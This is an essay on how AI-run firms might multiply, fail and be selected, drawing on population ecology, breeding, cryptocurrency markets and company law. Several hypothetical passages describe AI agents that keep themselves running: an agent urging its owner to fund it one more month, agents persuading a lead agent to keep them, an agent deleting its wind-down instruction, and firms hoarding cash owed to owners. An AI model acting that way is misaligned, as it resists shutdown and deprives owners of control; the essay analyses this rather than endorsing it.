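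Mortality measured only in normal years understates the risk. There is a 35 percent chance that ten years will pass without the shared fault, and anyone who measured mortality over such a decade would get 11 percent and conclude that the firms were safe. Likewise, an owner who tests a template on 20 copies in a normal year learns nothing about the fault.

Britain has already seen a mild case of mass firm births followed by mass deaths. In the West Midlands, only 30.6 percent of businesses born in 2019 survived five years, the lowest share of any region. The Office for National Statistics attributes this to an unusual number of new firms in business support services in 2019, followed by two years of heavy closures, largely because many businesses had registered at the same address. The figures don't show whether these businesses had a single owner, and nothing suggests a shared technical fault,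 but they noticeably lowered the survival rate of a region with about 229,000 businesses.

Customers would have trouble protecting themselves. Keeping a second bookkeeping firm in reserve doesn't protect a restaurant if both firms come from one template, and the restaurant may not be able to tell that they do. Lenders and insurers would face the same problem on a larger scale, because spreading money over 300 firms reduces risk only if the firms fail for different reasons.

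But repairs can spread as fast as faults. When the tax mistake turns up in one copy, the owner can correct it in the other 299 the same day, which no franchise chain could do with 300 human bookkeepers. Owners can also send each update to a few copies first and wait before sending it to the rest, as software companies often do. This catches faults that appear within days, but does little about a tax mistake that nobody notices until the annual accounts are due.

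## Disposable firms and durable firms

An owner with a good template can launch many firms and let most of them die, or put the same money into one firm and keep it going. Biologists describe a similar contrast among animals and plants using r and K, two letters from an equation for population growth. Organizational ecologists had borrowed the letters by 1980.

### Where r and K come from

The logistic equation describes a population that grows quickly and then levels off:

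dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of members, dN/dt is how fast that number changes, and K is the number at which growth stops. Pianka, in *Population Growth and Regulation*, defines r as births per head minus deaths per head. In a trade where each firm produces 0.7 copies a year and has a 0.2 chance of closing each year while there is plenty of room, r is 0.5. If K is 1,000, the trade gains about 5 firms a year when it has 10, 125 when it has 500, and none when it has 1,000. Growing from 10 firms to 500 takes about nine years. If r were 5, it would take about 11 months.

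The equation leaves out legitimation, so extra firms never help one another. It can also mislead people about K. Mallet's *The struggle for existence* traces the equation to Pierre Verhulst, who in 1838 wrote growth per head as r − αN, where α is the harm each member does by crowding the others. Growth stops when the population reaches r/α. The biologist Raymond Pearl popularized the version with K in a 1930 textbook, mainly because it made curves easier to fit. A 1953 ecology textbook named K the "carrying capacity." Pearl had used the logistic curve to predict that the US population would level off at 197 million, a number it passed in the 1960s.

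The two versions are the same equation, but they suggest different answers about cheap copying. If we treat K as a fixed limit, we will expect a higher r only to fill the market sooner. In Verhulst's version, with r at 0.5 and α at 0.0005, the population settles at 1,000. Doubling r raises that to 2,000, unless each firm also starts to crowd the others twice as much. The density-dependence model behaves like Verhulst's version, since a higher φ left more firms in the market.

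### Fast breeders and slow breeders

Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson used r and K in a theory of evolution in their 1967 book on island life. A newly colonized island has food to spare, so selection favors organisms that turn food into offspring fastest, which they called r-selection. On a full island, selection favors organisms that can get by on scarce food, which they called K-selection. Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002) point out in *r- and K-Selection Revisited* that MacArthur and Wilson's predictions about how organisms would evolve took up a single paragraph.

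The ecologist Eric Pianka went much further in 1970, with a table he had made for an elementary class. These are its main contrasts:

| | r-selection | K-selection |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Variable or unpredictable | Fairly constant or predictable |
| Deaths | Often catastrophic, whatever the density | Depend on density |
| Competition | Often lax | Usually keen |
| Selection favors | Fast development, early breeding, small bodies | Slow development, competitive ability, late breeding, larger bodies |
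| Life | Short | Long |
| Leads to | Productivity | Efficiency |

For about a decade, biologists sorted species into "r-selected" and "K-selected." One study compared two lizards, labeled the one that bred earlier and more often "r-selected," and predicted that it would have more food and more body fat. The predictions mostly held, but nobody had checked how crowded either lizard was or whether predators could explain the difference. It is easy to make the same mistake with firms by calling those that die young "r-strategists" and then using the label to explain why they died.

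Experiments supported MacArthur and Wilson better than Pianka. Laurence Mueller and colleagues bred some lines of fruit flies in uncrowded conditions and others in crowded ones. The uncrowded lines became better at multiplying when there was room and worse when there wasn't. In the crowded lines, larvae fed faster and climbed higher above the food before turning into pupae, rather than taking up the slow, careful life in Pianka's right-hand column.

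Biologists replaced the contrast with models based on which ages die more. In the simplest ones, more deaths among adults favor breeding early and putting more effort into it, while more deaths among the young favor the opposite. An equal rise in deaths at every age changes nothing unless crowding hurts some ages more than others. Reznick's studies of guppies in Trinidad show how hard the models are to apply. Guppies that live with large predators mature earlier and put more into breeding, as the theory predicted if predators mainly ate adults. But field measurements later showed that these guppies had higher death rates at every size, so the original explanation may fail unless crowding mainly kills young guppies.

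MacArthur and Wilson's basic point still stands. The traits that do best in an empty place may not do best in a full one. *Experimental Evidence for Density-Dependent Regulation and Selection on Trinidadian Guppy Life Histories* (Bassar, Lopez-Sepulcre and colleagues, 2013) describes renewed interest in this point among researchers who study how ecology and evolution affect each other. The age at which danger is greatest may matter for firms too. If new firms face most of the danger, an owner should spend on keeping the existing firm alive. If AI models go out of date so fast that established firms are in more danger, the owner should launch copies early.

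### Semiconductor makers

Jack Brittain and John Freeman applied the letters r and K to organizations in a 1980 chapter, *Organizational Proliferation and Density-Dependent Selection*, about companies that made semiconductors and other electronic parts. An r-strategist is built to enter a new market quickly, and a K-strategist to compete on efficiency once the market is crowded. New devices such as the transistor and the integrated circuit kept opening markets with almost no competitors. Quick, often newly founded firms moved in first, and as each market filled, the advantage passed to firms that could make the parts cheaply in volume.

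This argument rests on the history of one industry, and parts of that history don't fit it neatly. The big electronics companies that led in vacuum tubes had the size and experience to win the later, efficient stage, but by 1965 they had dropped out of the top five in American semiconductor sales, and by 1975 only RCA was still in the top ten. The firms that overtook them, such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild, were more specialized. Fairchild was also a new firm, founded by eight people who had left Shockley Semiconductor, an earlier start-up that failed quickly. So a quick entrant could become one of the leaders, but moving early didn't guarantee success.

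Carroll's 1984 review, *Organizational Ecology*, criticizes ecologists for assuming that a given kind of organization always follows a given strategy. The semiconductor makers are evidence for his criticism. An article in the management magazine strategy+business describes a similar sequence in many industries, in which scores or hundreds of firms rush into a new market, one design becomes standard, and most firms that chose another design close. The article acknowledges that some survivors may have been lucky.

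*The Logic of Propagation Strategies* later restated the theory in formal logic and derived its predictions from explicit assumptions. That makes the theory consistent, but it could still be false of semiconductor makers.

### The arithmetic of mass founding

Suppose a new firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making its owner $20,000 and otherwise makes nothing. Launches then bring in $20 each on average. If launching a firm costs $5, the owner gains an average of $15 per launch, but if it costs $50, the owner loses an average of $30. The lower cost alone makes it sensible to found firms that will almost certainly fail.

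Writing about restaurants in 1983, Freeman and Hannan found it hard to imagine that entrepreneurs would be "so perverse" as to favor the type that died much sooner. Carroll thought that perhaps the most serious problem in such studies was treating deaths as the main force in selection, because births matter too. When a launch costs $5, the type that dies sooner is the profitable choice, as token launchers have already found.

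The owner still needs money and patience. After 1,000 launches, which cost $5,000, the owner has a 37 percent chance of having had no successes. Reducing that to 5 percent takes about 3,000 launches and $15,000. Someone with $500 can afford 100 launches and has less than a 10 percent chance of any success. The launches also have to differ from one another, because copies of one firm tend to fail together.

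If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, spending half an hour on each firm uses up the whole $15 gain. Mass founding is therefore profitable only if nobody looks closely at most of the firms. Setting up a separate British company for each firm would also be too expensive. Opening and closing one costs £113, so at those odds a success would have to pay more than £113,000.

The odds will also get worse as other people make the same calculation. If a market has room for ten $20,000 successes a year, people will keep launching firms until together they spend about $200,000 a year. At $50 a launch, that means 4,000 launches, each with a 1 in 400 chance of success, and at $5 it means 40,000, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance. In Hopenhayn's model, people also keep starting firms until a new one is worth only what it costs to enter.

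### Leaving the bill with someone else

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they put into it but generally don't have to pay its debts themselves. This changes the $50 case if the owner pays only $5 and the other $45 is compute bought on credit, unpaid supplier bills and refunds owed to customers. The firm pays these debts if it succeeds, but they go unpaid if it fails.

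| Per 1,000 firms | Result |
|---|---|
| Owner | Gains about $15,000 |
| Creditors | Lose about $45,000 |
| Everyone together | Loses $30,000 |

The firms are as unsound as before, but with these numbers the owner now profits from founding one whenever creditors bear more than about 60 percent of the cost.

Some creditors can protect themselves. A compute supplier can ask for payment in advance, and presumably would after a few hundred failures. A customer who has prepaid for a year of bookkeeping has less protection, as does someone a firm harmed without ever doing business with them. Limited liability exists partly to let people take worthwhile risks without staking their homes. An owner with one firm still has that firm to lose, but an owner with a thousand has very little at stake in any one of them.

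### When one lasting firm is better

Most ordinary businesses depend on customers who come back. If winning a customer costs $200 and the customer then brings in $30 a month, the firm doesn't recover its money until the seventh month. A firm that lasts six weeks can't do business that way. It has to sell things that people buy once, quickly and without much thought.

Customers also have more reason to trust a durable firm. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 a month and could cheat its customers out of $5,000, but would then have to close. If it expects to last another 20 months, cheating means giving up $20,000. If it expects to last two, cheating means giving up only $2,000. Customers can be wary of a newly opened bookkeeper without doing this calculation. An owner can get around the problem by putting one trusted name on many short-lived firms, but then a scandal at any of them damages the name,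 so the firms are no longer fully disposable.

Fixed costs also favor one firm over many. An owner is unlikely to buy a $10,000 license fifty times for fifty firms that will each probably fail. Disposable firms suit trades where entry takes a web page and some compute.

How easily an existing firm can change is harder to judge. If AI-run firms turn out to be easier to change than the organizations Hannan and Freeman studied, owners can try a new idea in an existing firm and keep its name, customers and bank account. But if that firm is worth $20,000 and the experiment has a 1 percent chance of ruining it, trying the idea there costs $200 on average, compared with $5 for a separate firm. Sensible owners would probably make safe improvements in their durable firms and try risky ideas in disposable ones.

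Ecologists had a related argument about specialists and generalists. As Singh and Lumsden explain, Freeman and Hannan's theory predicted that specialists would survive short bad spells, while generalists would do better when conditions swung widely and each spell lasted a long time. A critic, Herriott, replied that in the second case the theory predicted a generalist made up of different specialists. Freeman and Hannan answered that a restaurant, unlike a multinational conglomerate, is too simple to be built that way. An owner with fifty small AI-run firms has something close to a conglomerate, and can close firms that no longer suit conditions and launch others. This works for changes that last for months, but it is cheaper to wait out a bad fortnight.

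### What each strategy rewards

Where owners found firms quickly and often, a trait spreads if it leads owners to copy the firms that have it. One template's firms might last a month and each be copied three times before closing, while another's last ten years and are each copied once a year. Starting from one firm each, the first template has 729 firms after six months and the second has one or two. A table of survival rates would still rank the first template far below the second.

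A firm template may be copied widely because its product is useful, or for other reasons. An owner with a thousand firms will probably judge them by their first week's figures, so a template that gets a burst of free sign-ups will be copied more than one that slowly wins loyal customers. A template could also spread because its firms print an advertisement for it on every invoice. The owner has no time to look closely, so the reason for a template's success may go unnoticed.

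When the market is full, new copies can't find customers. If each of those 729 firms gets copied 0.9 times on average instead of three, only about 58 are left after two years, while the second template's firm is still there. Staying open therefore matters more in a full market. Some ways of doing that are good for everybody, such as keeping customers happy and wasting little compute, but a firm can also store its customers' records in a format no rival can read or hoard cash it ought to return to its owner. Its agent can also recommend every month that the owner fund it for one more month.

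Avoiding closure matters more for a firm than avoiding death does for a guppy, because a firm that is never copied can keep its customers for as long as it stays open, while a guppy that never breeds leaves no descendants. Pianka wrote in 1978 that natural selection ultimately works only through differences in reproduction. Carroll thought this slightly too strong for organizations, because in principle they can live forever. Few firms last very long, though. Of the thousands of American firms in business during the Revolution, Hannan and Freeman counted 13 that were still independent in 1977 and seven more that survived as recognizable divisions of other companies.

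## Does faster turnover strengthen selection or chance?

When firms live for weeks instead of years, selection has many more rounds, but each round provides less evidence about which firms are good. Under simple assumptions, the extra rounds more than make up for the weaker evidence, and shortening lives from eight years to five weeks makes average quality rise about 15 times as fast. Most of that gain can disappear if firms close for reasons unrelated to quality, if founders keep starting from an old template, or if there are only a few templates. For traits that merely keep a firm open, by contrast, what new founders copy matters most.

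### More rounds, less evidence

Breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how much better the chosen parents are than the average of their generation, and heritability is the share of that difference their offspring inherit. If a farmer breeds only from sheep whose fleeces average a kilogram heavier than the flock's, and heritability is 0.3, the lambs will grow fleeces about 0.3 kilograms heavier than the old average.

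When firms are copied, the parents are the ones that owners choose to copy. A copy inherits its parent's template but not its luck, so heritability is the share of the variation in firms' results that comes from quality, meaning whatever a copy would inherit. Suppose that in any one year luck moves a firm's results twice as much as quality does, so that the variance due to luck is four times as large. Good and bad luck partly cancel out over a life of T years, and heritability is T/(T + 4).

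Suppose also that owners copy the best 38 percent of firms, which makes the selection differential one standard deviation of firms' results. The response is then the square root of the heritability. The response falls more slowly than heritability because luck also spreads out results, so the top firms look further ahead of the rest.

| Average life | Heritability | Gain per generation | Gain per year |
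|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 1 year | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 years (five weeks) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.56 |

A gain of 1 would make the average firm as good as one that used to beat 84 percent of the others. If firms' lives were 80 times shorter, the yearly gain would be about 15 times as large.

The model overstates the benefit of very short lives because it assumes that a firm's results are informative from the first day. If no customers arrive in the first month, a firm that lives five weeks produces only about a week of evidence. The fastest gain then comes from lives of about two months.

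French dairy breeders have shortened the time between generations. They used to wait for a young bull's daughters to give milk before deciding whether to breed from him widely, but since about 2009 they have been able to judge him from his DNA. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared bulls of three breeds born before and after the change. The gap between generations shrank by a factor of 1.7 to 2, but yearly genetic improvement rose by only 33 to 71 percent. It rose least in Holsteins, whose generations had shortened the most.

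Breeders can choose animals early because they have records from many others. *Genomic Selection for Any Dairy Breeding Program via Optimized Investment* cites an estimate that, with generations half as long, breeders need performance records from about 2,000 animals just to match the old method for a typical trait. An owner of copied firms can also pool evidence. If 300 copies of a template each last five weeks, the owner has about 30 years of results, and heritability rises from 2 percent to 88 percent. But this only helps the owner choose between templates, and it assumes that the copies don't all have the same good or bad luck.

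### Closures that have nothing to do with quality

The selection differential depends on why firms close. If the 620 worst performers among 1,000 firms close in a round and owners copy the other 380, the differential is one standard deviation of performance. If owners instead close 310 firms because they have lost interest or a supplier has withdrawn a model, and only the other 310 close because they did worst, the differential falls to 0.72. If 558 of the 620 closures are unrelated to performance, it falls to 0.26. The turnover recorded in a business register would be the same in all three cases.

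Batch closures also destroy useful discoveries. If one of an owner's 300 copies has found a better way to chase unpaid invoices, and the owner shuts all 300 to try something else, the improvement is lost unless somebody noticed it.

Pump.fun may be an extreme case, since even the creators with the best records did no better than others with their next tokens. If success carries over so little from one token to the next, heritability is close to zero, and selection will produce little response however many rounds there are.

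### Starting again from the old template

The yearly gains in the table assume that every new firm copies a survivor, but many founders won't. Some will download the public version of a template, and others will distrust a copy that strangers' agents have been editing for a year.

Let R be the response per generation, and let c be the share of new firms that copy survivors. The rest start from the old template, whose quality we can call zero. The average is cR after one round and c(cR + R) after two. The sum keeps growing by smaller and smaller steps, and it never passes

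cR/(1 − c)

| Average life | R | Limit if half copy survivors | Limit if 90% copy survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0.82 | 0.82 | 7.3 |
| 1 year | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 years | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.4 |

The limit depends on the gain per generation, not per year, so faster turnover lowers it. If 90 percent of new firms copy survivors, five-week firms get most of the way to their limit in about two years. Eight-year firms take 16 years to reach the same level and then keep improving. If only half copy survivors, the eight-year firms are ahead after a single generation. The original templates would run out of useful differences long before reaching 7.3, so that figure is unrealistic, but the ranking would probably hold.

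Starting again from a clean template keeps a trait from building up very far. Owners can easily avoid this limit by saving the best version as the new template, but the limit is useful when the trait is one nobody wants.

### Twenty lineages or a million

Selection requires variation. If 10,000 firms run on 20 templates, and each template's owner sends every change to all the firms using it, only 20 lineages can change independently.

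Population geneticists have long had a formula for the chance that a new variant, starting in a single member, eventually takes over a whole population. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, credit it to Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura. In its simplest version, with N members and a variant that has a relative advantage of s, the chance is

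(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

| Independent lineages | No effect | 1% advantage | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0% | practically zero |

Among 20 lineages, a slightly better template has a 6 percent chance of taking over, compared with 5 percent for a change with no effect and 4.1 percent for a slightly harmful one. Among a million lineages, the better template is 20,000 times as likely to take over as the change with no effect. It still fails 98 times in 100, mostly because new variants tend to disappear while they are rare. Under the formula's assumptions, a variant that exists in one firm has about a 37 percent chance of leaving no copies in the next round.

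Chance dominates when the advantage is smaller than about 1/(2N), which is 2.5 percent for 20 lineages. Faster turnover doesn't remove this problem, because drift also happens generation by generation. In the same model, a change with no effect takes about 2N generations to take over, if it does. For 20 lineages that is 40 generations, or 320 years if each lasts eight years and about four years if each lasts five weeks. Shorter lives therefore speed up drift proportionally, while the gain from selection rises by less.

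The formula assumes that a variant doesn't change the size of the population. Joshi and colleagues drop that assumption. If a variant lets the environment support more members of every type, its chance of taking over can rise well above the usual figure, at least in medium-sized populations. Among AI-run firms, this might be a template that makes firms so honest that customers start to trust their rivals as well. Helping rivals gives the template no relative advantage, but the larger population weakens drift while the template spreads.

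French Holsteins show how faster turnover can reduce the number of lineages. Inbreeding among the bulls, measured from DNA, rose by 0.08 percentage points a year before the switch to genomic selection and by 0.55 points a year after it. The other two breeds showed no significant change on that measure. Doublet and colleagues suspect that Holstein breeders relied heavily on a few elite bulls. Owners of AI-run firms will be tempted to do the same, since copying this month's best template costs almost nothing.

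### Luck that looks like quality

In 1991 the management scholar Daniel Levinthal used a random walk to explain why old firms close less often than young ones. In a random walk, a quantity moves up or down by chance, and each move starts from wherever the last one ended. In a simple version, every firm starts with three units of capital. Each quarter it gains or loses one unit on the toss of a coin, and it closes when it has none left.

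All firms in this game are equally good. In the first year 12.5 percent close, followed by 18.8 percent of the remaining firms in the second and 13.9 percent in the third, and the rate keeps falling after that. About 50 percent are still open after five years and 36 percent after ten, close to real American survival rates. The match is partly luck, and the first year fits badly, since about 20 percent of real establishments close in their first year. Still, a closure rate that falls with age clearly doesn't prove that the weak firms closed first. The old firms in the game are safe because they have money. A copy wouldn't inherit that money, so an owner who copied only the oldest firms would gain nothing.

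*Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues that random variation explains several patterns that management scholars had attributed to systematic causes, and cites Levinthal's model as a precedent. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that a longer test can be worse than a shorter one. They simulate 50 firms, each skilled or unskilled with equal probability. A firm's performance is its skill plus luck, and in every period the worst-performing tenth close and new firms replace them.

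If luck changes every period, the share of skilled firms rises steadily. If each firm draws its luck once, at birth, and a few draws are enormous, the share rises at first and then falls back to about half. This is because only firms with extraordinary results last long, and those results come more from luck than skill. In this case, a firm that has lasted 100 periods is less likely to be skilled than one that has lasted 20. If lasting luck is drawn from a normal distribution, the share doesn't fall back.

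In online business, the effects of luck tend to last, and a few firms do far better than the rest. A firm that a celebrity happens to mention in its first week may have customers for years. An online business owner would therefore do better to copy firms that have done fairly well for a while than the most successful one.

### Firms that are still changing

Closures can also remove the wrong firms when firms improve at different speeds. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, simulated 200 firms that each make 20 yes-or-no decisions, half in an area such as product research and half in one such as marketing. The value of each decision depends on seven others, so changing one can make others worse. Each firm tries two changes per period. Without closures, firms reach about the same average performance after 100 periods, whatever their search method.

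Levinthal and Posen then let firms close during the simulation, with weaker performers at greater risk. They compared the survivors with the firms that would have performed best at the end if none had closed. With mild selection, which removed about half the firms, roughly 40 percent of the survivors would not have been in the top half, compared with about 50 percent if survivors had been picked at random. These firms could find out whether a change worked only by making it.

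Strong selection removed about 95 percent of firms, and between 65 and 77 percent of the survivors were not among the best firms, depending on how the firms searched. Random closure would have produced an error of about 95 percent, so selection did better than chance, but it still removed most of the best firms. The error was lowest for firms that could check a change before making it. Firms that worked on the product first and left marketing until period 30 had the highest error, because their early results were a poor guide to how they would end up.

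A single early cull caused even more errors. To represent venture capitalists deciding whom to fund, Levinthal and Posen judged every firm once, in period 15. With mild selection, the error rate rose by 17 to 33 percent. An owner who launches 50 firms and closes 45 after a month is doing the same kind of cull.

Among AI-run firms, faster turnover could strengthen either selection or chance. Agents that rewrite their own procedures every week will have erratic results, which makes early closures more arbitrary. But agents can also test a new pricing rule on simulated customers before using it on real ones, and in the simulation that kind of advance testing made selection more accurate.

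Selection works among real companies, but not only on efficiency. In 2008 the economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied American producers of simple goods such as ready-mixed concrete and white bread, whose output researchers can measure in physical quantities. Efficient plants were more likely to survive, but the strength of demand for a plant's product mattered more.

### Cryptocurrencies and the neutral model

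If chance dominated a market where founding is cheap, the market should look as if no product were better than any other. Cryptocurrencies provide a test. In *Evolutionary dynamics of the cryptocurrency market*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2017) followed 1,469 coins from April 2013 to May 2017. From the end of 2014, about seven new coins appeared and about seven disappeared each week, so the number actively traded stayed fairly steady.

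They compared the market with a neutral model, in which market shares change only by drift. The model has 100,000 units of money. Every week each unit goes into the same coin as a randomly chosen unit from the week before, so a big coin attracts more money only because it is big. Occasionally a unit starts a new coin instead, at a rate that gives seven new coins a week. The simulation begins with one coin, as the real market began with Bitcoin.

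This reproduced four features of the real market: how shares divide between a few giants and many tiny coins, how many coins pass through the top ranks, how long a coin keeps its rank, and the roughly straight-line decline in Bitcoin's share over those years. ElBahrawy and colleagues conclude that investors showed no detectable agreement about which coin was best.

Brigatti and Mendes (2021), in *Testing macroecological theories in cryptocurrency market*, disagree. They used data on 3,588 coins up to February 2020 and looked closely at the period when the number of coins was stable. The neutral theory they tested predicts that smaller coins should be more common, but in the data mid-sized coins were the most common. The values of some groups of coins also moved together, whereas a neutral model assumes that coins barely affect one another.

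This is good evidence against strict neutrality, but it doesn't show that better coins win. As Brigatti and Mendes acknowledge, purely statistical processes can also produce the shape they found. *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse* (2018) starts from a neutral model but puts small coins at a disadvantage because buyers find them less appealing. That model also departs from pure chance, but the advantage comes from size rather than merit.

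Chance also matters unusually much for coins. Many were close copies of Bitcoin, and most buyers wanted the price to rise, so there was little quality for selection to act on. Selection has more to act on among bookkeeping firms, which can get a tax return right or wrong. Chance will matter more for AI-run firms that sell things customers can't easily judge, such as investment tips.

### Can companies evolve at all?

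The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that companies don't evolve in the biological sense. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, starts from the Price equation, which in its simplest form says

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Relative fitness here means leaving more copies than the average member does. Covariance measures how far two things vary together, so a trait spreads only if members that have more of it leave more copies. The simple form also assumes that offspring resemble their parents. Companies resemble their parents poorly, because much of a company's character comes from its senior people, and a chief executive can't be copied into a new company. If a company's great-great-grandchildren no longer resemble it, the effects of selection can't build up over more than about four generations.

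Yudkowsky accepts that bad companies go bankrupt, but he compares this to short-lived stars being rarer in the sky than long-lived ones. The long-lived stars are more common, but new stars don't inherit a tendency to burn slowly. Bankruptcy is a single crude test, and the complicated features of companies come from the people who designed them.

His main objection doesn't apply to firms made from a template, because a template is a set of files that can be copied exactly. But he also concluded that tiny machines that copy themselves perfectly wouldn't evolve, since no copy has an advantage over the others. AI-run firms would therefore need a source of differences, such as owners who tinker or agents that edit their own instructions. Those differences would also have to stay useful for many generations, which is doubtful when the underlying AI models change every few months.

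Time also limits selection. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. That would take 64 years at one generation a month, or about 15 years at one a week.

He is probably right that closures alone won't design anything elaborate. If half of all firms close each month, each round supplies at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten years of monthly rounds supply at most 120 bits, enough to store about 15 letters, while a template may contain thousands of words. People and AI models will write those words, and market selection will mostly choose between finished versions.

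A commenter below the essay replies that big consequences don't always require an elaborate new design. The commenter imagines machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A single machine that lost the circuit could start an explosion of copies, with one step of selection and no new invention.

### Traits that only keep a firm open

The equivalent for a firm is losing the instruction to wind down when its prospects are hopeless. An agent could delete that instruction while tidying up its own files, and the firm would then survive a little longer than firms that still had it.

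In a hypothetical population of 10,000 firms, 100 have lost the instruction. Ordinary firms close at 10 percent a month and these 100 close at 8 percent, so the group loses eight firms a month. About 1,000 new firms replace the closures each month. If every founder copies a surviving firm at random, about ten of the new firms will lack the instruction, and the group grows by two. If only half the founders copy survivors and the rest start from a clean template, about five new firms will lack it, and the group shrinks by three.

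The trait neither spreads nor declines when 80 percent of new firms copy survivors, because firms with the trait close at 80 percent of the rate of firms without it. A stronger trait that cut closures by four-fifths would spread as long as more than 20 percent of new firms copied survivors.

The pace of turnover doesn't appear in that condition, so it affects how fast the trait spreads or disappears, but not which of the two happens. That depends on where founders get their templates. If all founders copy survivors, the firms without the instruction go from 1 percent of the population to half in about 19 years, or in just under two if openings and closures all happen ten times as fast. If half the founders start clean, the population loses the trait, and the faster population loses it ten times as quickly.

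Short lives give traits like refusing to close an edge over useful ones. Keeping good accounts barely affects whether a firm survives five weeks, because luck matters much more over that time. Refusing to close affects survival directly, however short the typical life is. An owner who copies whichever firms are still running after a month will therefore pick up a refusal to close more reliably than competence.

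The arithmetic holds only if the clean template is free of the fault. If the fault gets into a popular public template, founders who start fresh will spread it, and copying older survivors becomes the safer choice.

### Firms, templates or owners

A trait can help one firm while harming the owner who launched it, so the outcome depends on what is being copied. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses a version of the Price equation that splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

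total change = selection between groups + average selection within groups

A group could be a firm made up of people and AI agents, or an owner with many firms. Suppose two owners have 100 firms each, and some of the firms hoard cash that they ought to return to their owner. Hoarding helps a firm survive, but an owner whose firms return their cash has more money to launch new ones.

| | Owner A | Owner B | Together |
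|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding firms now | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Hoarding firms a year later | 72 of 87 | 30 of 130 | 102 of 217 (47%) |

Hoarding becomes more common within each owner's group, rising from 80 to 83 percent for A and from 20 to 23 percent for B. It becomes less common across the two groups combined because B's firms multiply faster. These numbers are invented, and with a smaller gap between the owners, hoarding would have become more common overall. Selection between owners can restrain a trait like this only if owners differ in how much of it their firms have and it costs the owners money.

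Selection also happens inside a single firm. Levinthal and Marino (2013), in *Three Facets of Organizational Adaptation*, argue that explaining how organizations adapt has to include selection among a firm's own routines. An AI-run firm might run five versions of a sales script and drop the worst every Friday. This process doesn't depend on firms being founded or dying, so faster turnover of firms adds nothing to it. Harré extends the idea to the AI agents within a firm, treating them as units of selection separate from the human staff. An agent that is good at persuading the lead agent to keep it running could spread inside a firm that would be better off without it.

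Templates are probably the most important level, since they are copied exactly and can spread even if their firms soon close. When one owner writes the template, pays for the launches and keeps the profits, the owner will drop a template that loses money. When a vendor sells the template to strangers and earns a fee on each launch, the template spreads according to how well it sells to founders. The firms' survival then affects its spread only to the extent that new buyers hear about it.

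## Company law as a limit on founding

A template can spread only as fast as people use it to found firms, and most firms have to be registered as companies. Company law slows founding in several ways. Britain checks founders' identities, Delaware is considering a committee that would approve AI-run companies one at a time, and in August 2026 Argentina's governing party backed away from allowing companies with no responsible person. A filing fee makes every launch more expensive, and a capital requirement limits how many firms an owner can keep open at once.

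### Who signs, owns and answers for a company

A British private company needs at least one shareholder and at least one director. The shareholder can be another company, but at least one director must be a living person. The company must also name the people who really control it, generally anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. The company is responsible for its own debts, but a court can make directors pay if they kept trading after insolvency had become unavoidable, and can ban them from running companies for up to 15 years.

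American states require less. The members who own an LLC can be other companies, so there may be several layers of ownership between an LLC and a human being. In Delaware an "authorized person" has to sign the certificate that creates an LLC, and the legal definition of a person covers companies and trusts but doesn't mention software. Neither Delaware nor Wyoming sets a minimum capital. Founders mostly encounter the requirement for a human being when they apply for a tax number or a bank account.

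Argentina is stricter. According to the business newspaper El Cronista, current law does not provide for a company without people behind it. Most companies need at least two members, who must put in a minimum amount of capital.

### Can software control a company already?

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already lets software control a company, although no legislature had decided that it should. A person sets up an LLC as its only member. The LLC's operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The person then resigns, and the company continues with no members.

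Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has gone without a member for a set time, often 90 days. Bayern argued that under the model law several states had adopted, this was a default that the operating agreement could override. He also described a way around the rule, in which two LLCs become each other's only member.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the argument and found it alarming. He expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime, because a program can't go to prison. He wrote that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that a company could move to another legal system quickly and easily. Governments, especially American ones, didn't know who controlled the companies on their registers. If one government tried to keep software-controlled companies out, others would compete for the registrations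 it turned away.

Bayern inferred a great deal from what the statutes don't forbid. A judge faced with an unpaid creditor and no owner to question would have good reason to read the statutes differently. LoPucki's point about registers is stronger, because a court can dissolve an ownerless company only if somebody notices it and brings a case.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) starts from John Nay's view that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay, an entrepreneur, argued along the same lines in *Science* in 2023. His coauthor, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, is Delaware's Secretary of State. Nay has an interest in the matter, since his company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership that is developing Delaware's framework.

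According to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, Patibanda-Sanchez thought a year earlier that an AI agent could raise money or buy companies but probably couldn't form an LLC, because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. Her view is compatible with Nay's, which was about running a company rather than forming one.

The human steps slow down founding only if they take time for each company. If an owner spends five minutes approving each one, 300 companies take 25 hours, but a single approval for the whole batch takes five minutes.

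### Delaware's draft

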